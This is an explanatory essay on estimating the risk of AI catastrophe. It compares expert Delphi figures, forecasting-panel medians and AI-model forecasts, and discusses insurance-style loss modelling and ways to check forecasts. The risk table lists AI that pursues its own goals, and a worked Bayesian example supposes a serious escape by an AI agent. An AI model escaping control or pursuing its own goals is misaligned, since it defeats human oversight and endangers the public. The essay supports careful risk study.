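|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The five that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigation were environmental harm, inequality and three of the risks in the table. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigation short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The drop from one column to the next is therefore a poor guide to what any actual law would achieve.

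The figures can't be added to get the total risk either. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if the same event would set off all of them. The categories also overlap. An AI-designed pathogen could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability, so the same imagined disaster may have raised both figures.

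The experts also rated vulnerability, which Saeri and colleagues defined as exposure plus sensitivity. Exposure was how much a group's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI, and sensitivity was how much the group would suffer if the hazard occurred. Across most risks, the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. Health care scored high on loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI. Farming, which shared a category with manufacturing, scored lower, as did hotels and restaurants.

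These ratings make sense for harms that come from using AI. They are less convincing for attacks, because a farm that uses no AI could still lose its crop to a disease designed with AI. The ratings also have no separate score for coping, so a bank that could run for a week without its computers and one that would fail in an hour share the same "finance" rating. Vulnerability is rated on a scale from 1 to 5, so multiplying it by the probabilities would not give an expected loss for each sector.

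The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. The public is in the same position with aircraft and medicines, where law and liability give manufacturers a reason to be careful.

### Why another panel gave 0.3 per cent

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts from industry, universities and government, which had 339 members at its launch (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, the panel's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is about 70 times as high as the panel's estimate for 2030.

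Much of that gap comes from what counts as a catastrophe. The institute meant the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive, or about 800 million, while the Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths or a sum of money. Comparing the thresholds in money and in deaths shows how loosely the term is used:

| Forecast | Deaths | Or money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
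| Expert panel, "major harm event" | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Expert panel, "global catastrophe" | About 800 million | No such route | None |

On the Delphi scale, $100 billion of fraud and a million deaths are equally catastrophic, so an expert who thought mainly about money could give a high figure without expecting many people to die. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot showed that some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The study also asked about total harm over five years rather than harm from a single event, so steady losses from cybercrime might have counted.

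The panel's own answers show how much the threshold matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050. If such an event did happen, the experts thought there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Taken together, the two answers imply roughly 15 per cent by 2031:

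0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15

The same people who gave 0.3 per cent for the larger catastrophe therefore gave about 15 per cent for the smaller one, which is 50 times as high. This suggests that the two groups disagree much less than their headline figures imply, although definitions may not explain exactly that much of the gap with the Delphi study, because 50 deaths is a far lower bar than a million.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The panel gave 0.08 per cent by 2030 if AI progressed slowly and 1 per cent if it progressed rapidly, so the answer depends heavily on the rate of progress a person assumes. "Business as usual" in the Delphi study fixed what governments and companies would do about AI risk, but not how fast AI would improve. The panel was asked about catastrophes that AI directly caused, while several Delphi categories, such as competition between developers, are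 conditions that make a catastrophe more likely.

The two studies also used different summaries, averages for the Delphi study and medians for the institute's. Both are valid, but a few very worried experts can raise an average a lot while barely changing a median. If nine people say 0.1 per cent and one says 50 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent but the median is 0.1 per cent.

The choice of people probably explains some of the remaining gap. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, partly through a public self-nomination form, and had them rate the dangers they worked on. They acknowledge that these specialists may be unusually worried, and that specialists have tended to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. That pattern did not hold for the smaller event in the institute's survey, to which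 superforecasters gave a probability of 70 per cent and experts 62 per cent. Nobody has put the same question to both groups, so it is impossible to say precisely how much of the gap is real disagreement.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models, introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). It puts its questions to four leading models and takes the median answer. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of people, the models gave higher figures than the experts at every date:

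| By the end of | Four AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Assuming faster progress over the next six months than the models had forecast raised their estimates for 2030 by a factor of 1.42.

Forecasts made by AI models are easy to repeat, so the institute can update them whenever a new model comes out. There is also some reason to trust them, since in July a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, notes that such tests have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. A model that is good at predicting elections and share prices may be no better than others at predicting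 an event that has never happened. It has probably also been trained on many of the human forecasts, in which case its agreement with them is weak evidence that either is right.

### Pricing an AI disaster as insurers price terrorism

Insurers estimate losses for a living and have money at stake if they are wrong. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the American government use insurers to study AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism.

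After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to share the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and all but the smallest relevant insurers must estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury gives insurers the exact coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. In one modelled attack on nuclear plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

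This exercise is unusually good at measuring exposure, because insurers know which buildings and businesses they cover near those coordinates. It assumes the response rather than measuring it, but the Treasury could ask for a second estimate that assumes the cloud service is down for a month. The difference between the two estimates would show how much a faster recovery is worth. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

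The insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, which fills in the consequence column of Kaplan and Garrick's table, but they don't estimate the probability of the attack. Their estimate also covers mainly insured losses, so for a collapse of democracy it would count the property damage and leave out most of the other harm.

Carpenter and colleagues consider the objection that, unlike most terrorist attacks, an AI catastrophe might be global and set off other catastrophes. They reply that many AI disasters would cause familiar kinds of damage, and that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001. This reply works for a cyberattack on a bank, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe that would also bankrupt the insurers.

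CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from ordinary business policies because they find the risks too broad and obscure to price. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests selling the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a defined disaster happens. The interest would give a rough market estimate of the disaster's probability. If investors wanted 4 percentage points more than on a safe bond, and would lose everything in the disaster, they presumably thought its chance was below 4 per cent a year, since part of the extra interest would be a reward for taking the risk. No bond could put a useful price on human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money.

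### How anyone could check an estimate

Checking a risk estimate against actual accidents can take a long time, and for nuclear power it took decades and hundreds of reactors. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for some 14,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores had melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melt per 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the study covered American designs and the same tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima.

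Forecasts of global catastrophe are hard to test because there is only one world to observe. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, forecasts of 0.3 per cent and 3 per cent will both look right, because both implied that this outcome was very likely. The Delphi figures are easier to test because they are higher and there are more of them. If all 18 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of occurring by September 2030, the expected number of catastrophes by then would be at least 1.8. If none occurred, that would be evidence against the experts' estimates, but only weak evidence if the risks tend to occur together. People would also have to agree on whether something like a "global loss of privacy" had occurred.

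A more practical approach is to test forecasts of earlier events that bear on the larger question. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to find such events for AI risk. Suppose someone gives catastrophe by 2050 a 1 per cent chance. They think a serious escape by an AI agent before 2028 has a 60 per cent chance if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. If the escape happens, their estimate should rise to:

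(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.03

If it doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 0.5 per cent. This shows whether people update consistently and can predict the early events, but it can't show that the 60 and 20 per cent were right.

The wording of such questions needs care. The institute's experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because the company had already released the models, so a forecaster who had foreseen it almost exactly would have got no credit.

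The cyber models are the easiest to check, because attacks are frequent and someone often counts the losses. The institute's experts forecast that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $35 billion in 2028 if AI progressed slowly, and to $50 billion if it progressed rapidly. By 2029 anyone will be able to compare those forecasts with the reported losses. If the forecasts are wrong, nobody could tell from the total alone whether the experts had misjudged the number of attackers, their success rate or the damage. To find out, investigators would have to record failed attacks as well as successful ones, and victims would have to report how long they took to recover.
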